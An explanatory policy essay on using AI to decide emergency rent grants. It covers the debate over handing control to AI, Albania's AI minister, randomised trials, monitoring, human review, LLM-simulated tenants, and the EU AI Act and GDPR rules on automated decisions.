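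His rivals say much the same. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*.

So the dispute is more about whether Anthropic accepts the principle than about the principle itself. Mills cites a February interview in which Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" when lives or safety are at stake, and an old Anthropic slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". But she reports that Amodei has also said people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks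 that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Axios stands by its report.

Amodei distinguishes between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He has mixed views on automating tasks and thinks other companies do too. The distinction is useful but doesn't settle what a benefits office should do, because deciding a family's claim is both a bounded task and a use of government power over that family.

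Five days later, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that elected governments should shape AI's future. Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" with four parts: AI does what people want, and people can step in when it goes wrong; developers are open about risks and incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage the risks; and the public can be confident that AI is used for good. Donald Trump has dismissed international guardrails, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026).

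The British proposal is mainly about the most capable models, especially those that might soon build their own successors. It doesn't cover whether an official should approve every rent grant. But an office can test its own system against the first part of the proposal by checking whether staff notice when the system goes wrong and can stop it.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister, with responsibility for public procurement. He promised it would make government tenders free of corruption. Diella had started that year as an assistant on a government website, helping people get documents.

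Despite the title, legal responsibility stayed with a person. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so parliament could still hold someone to account. The promise about corruption is less convincing, because the people who write the criteria for a tender or maintain the software can still be bribed. In December 2025 the head of the state agency that developed Diella was placed under house arrest in an investigation into alleged tender-rigging. The allegations concerned people at the agency, not decisions by Diella.

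### Four questions about the rent fund

Before it lets a system decide anything about the rent fund, the council could ask four questions:

1. Is the task to predict something or to change it?
2. Are conditions stable?
3. Will the decisions alter the data that the system later learns from?
4. Who set the aim, and who can contest the result?

**Predicting or changing.** The fund is meant to prevent evictions, so choosing who gets a grant requires knowing how much it would lower each household's risk of eviction, not just how high that risk is. A predictor fitted to past evictions would put the households deep in arrears first, although grants to them prevent only a fifth as many evictions as grants to other households. A real council wouldn't know how many evictions would occur with the grant, because nobody has received it before.

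A small randomised trial before the main scheme could help supply them. The city can pay only half of the households that qualify, so choosing the first recipients by lot needn't leave more people without help. By the standard formula, a trial that gave the grant to about 140 households newly behind on rent and withheld it from another 140 would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in evictions from 15% to 5%. Detecting a fall from 40% to 38% would take far more households than the city has. The trial might therefore show that grants work for one group but leave the council unsure about the other. Evictions take months, so the council would have to rely at first on an earlier sign, such as missed rent.

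**Conditions are not stable.** In the old records, most people who fell behind may have lost their jobs, whereas now many have jobs but can't pay for heating. A language model can draw on accounts of earlier energy shocks, but little evidence shows how well such models forecast the effects of new rules.

One safeguard is to have the system abstain on unfamiliar cases and pass them to an official. If it abstained on 15% of 3,000 applications, and an official needed half an hour for each of those, the work would take 225 hours, or a week for six officials. Abstaining helps with new kinds of household, but not with familiar kinds that now behave differently, because the system can't detect the change.

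Monitoring can catch some of those. Suppose the system gives each of 400 households a 10% chance of missing next month's rent. About 40 should miss it, and if households miss rent independently of one another, the number should rarely exceed 52. If 70 miss it, the council should stop using the scores until it knows why. An expiry date adds protection. If the scheme ends on 31 March unless the council votes to renew it, its supporters have to show that it works. Robodebt had no such deadline and continued for years after tribunals began rejecting its method.

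**Effects on the data.** Households that get a grant are less likely to be evicted, so a system retrained on the results might wrongly rate similar households as low risk. Some tenants might also delay their rent to qualify, and some landlords might threaten eviction to get their arrears paid. The council should record every score and payment. It could also keep choosing a small share of recipients at random, which would show whether the grants still work as people adapt to the rules.

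**Authority and appeal.** The elected council should choose between preventing the most evictions, helping the worst-off and giving everyone an equal chance. Applicants need reasons for a refusal and a quick appeal, since a six-month appeal is useless to someone whose rent is due on Friday. Appeals should also be able to change the rule, which did not happen under Robodebt. If several appeals succeed for the same reason, the council should reopen every similar case.

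Based on these answers, the council could use AI to read the documents and approve clear cases at once, while officials decide any refusals. Officials should handle these because a mistaken refusal may lead to a family losing its home, whereas a mistaken approval costs the city €1,000. The council could use the trial's results to decide which group to pay first, but it shouldn't rank households by a risk score fitted to past evictions. The council also needs a way to make payments when its computers are down. The Associated Press reports that a cyberattack in November forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline.

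Forecasting the number of applications next week, so that a manager can plan staffing, would need far fewer safeguards. It is purely a prediction, the actual number is known within days, and nobody loses a home because of a small error.

### Does human review work?

Many authorities rely on a human reviewer as their main safeguard, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight, and that the policies can give false reassurance about faulty systems.

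In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses mainly in decision-making tasks. It tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Few of these experiments resemble a benefits office, but they are evidence against assuming that adding a person always improves decisions.

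Reviewers sometimes catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault made a child-protection tool show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information about the families, as did the Colorado teams.

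This suggests that review works best when the reviewer knows something the system doesn't. A rent official could phone the tenant and write down a provisional decision before seeing the system's recommendation. She would also need enough time for the call, and managers who won't penalise her for disagreeing. The council can test whether review works by inserting made-up cases with wrong recommendations. If officials approve 80 of 100 wrong recommendations, the review offers little protection.

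### Trying the policy on simulated tenants

A council in a hurry might ask a language model to play thousands of tenants and see how they respond to the grant. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, propose three conditions for using such simulations:

- Officials should not treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical result. Old records of how such a group behaves may reflect discrimination, so developers should also check the simulation against the group's own account of its experience.
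- The people being simulated should take part. They should help to choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, and be able to dispute the interpretation before it influences a policy.
- Someone should be accountable. The official record should show who made each important choice, someone other than the body that commissioned the simulation should validate it, and people affected should have a way to challenge its use.

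They worry partly about misuse. A simulation of immigrants could help a government design better support for them or find the most effective way to deport them. They also worry that a simulation can make a political question about who gets resources look technical, which moves power from elected officials to the people who built the model.

The conditions are demanding, and one goes too far. Luo and colleagues would count any difference between a simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the simulation, but tenants can be wrong about how a new grant will affect them. Tenants also need time to take part, which is scarce in an emergency, so a city could set up a tenants' panel in advance.

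Even a convincing simulation may get the effect of a policy wrong. Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, who study online communities, recommend running each simulated case with and without the intervention and then asking two separate questions. Let p₁ be the eviction rate without the grant and p₀ the rate with it. If the grant never causes an eviction, the chance that a household evicted without the grant would have kept its home with it is

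1 − p₀ / p₁.

For the newly behind households, this is 1 − 5/15, or about 67%. The chance that a household which kept its home with the grant would have lost it otherwise is

1 − (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀),

which is 1 − 85/95, or about 11%. So the grant would have saved most of the households that were evicted without it, but most of the households that received it would have kept their homes anyway. A minister could quote the first figure to defend the scheme, and an opponent could quote the second to attack it.

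If the rates come from a simulation, both figures describe only the simulated city. Goyal and colleagues say the figures' relevance to policy depends on how closely the simulated rates match real ones. The council could test the simulation on an earlier grant with known results, provided the language model's training data didn't include those results. It would still need to trial the new grant.

### What the law requires

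The European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act, bans some practices, including social scoring, and classes other uses as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says the high-risk uses include some that control access to essential public services. A system that decides who is eligible for rent support would normally count as high-risk.

The Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. The people who oversee them must have the competence, training and authority for the job, and must be able to override the system. Public bodies must also assess the likely effects on people's fundamental rights before using one.

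These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. A system in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

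According to Legal 500, under the Commission's draft guidelines a system can be high-risk even if a person is involved in the decision. A system that does only a narrow preparatory task, such as sorting scanned documents, may be exempt from the duties for high-risk systems, but not if it profiles people, for example by scoring households.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them, with some exceptions. One exception allows a public authority to make such decisions if a law authorises them and protects the people affected. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A public authority therefore can't safely assume that the rule doesn't apply just because an official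 signs whatever the system recommends.

Britain has relaxed its version of this rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more solely automated decisions, but sets tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. People must still be able to get information about a significant automated decision, contest it and have a person intervene.

Under the new European dates, a short emergency scheme could end before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. This would happen if the city launched its rent system in January 2027 and closed it that spring. Data protection law would cover the scheme throughout, but the council would decide for itself whether to run a trial, monitor the results or set an expiry date.
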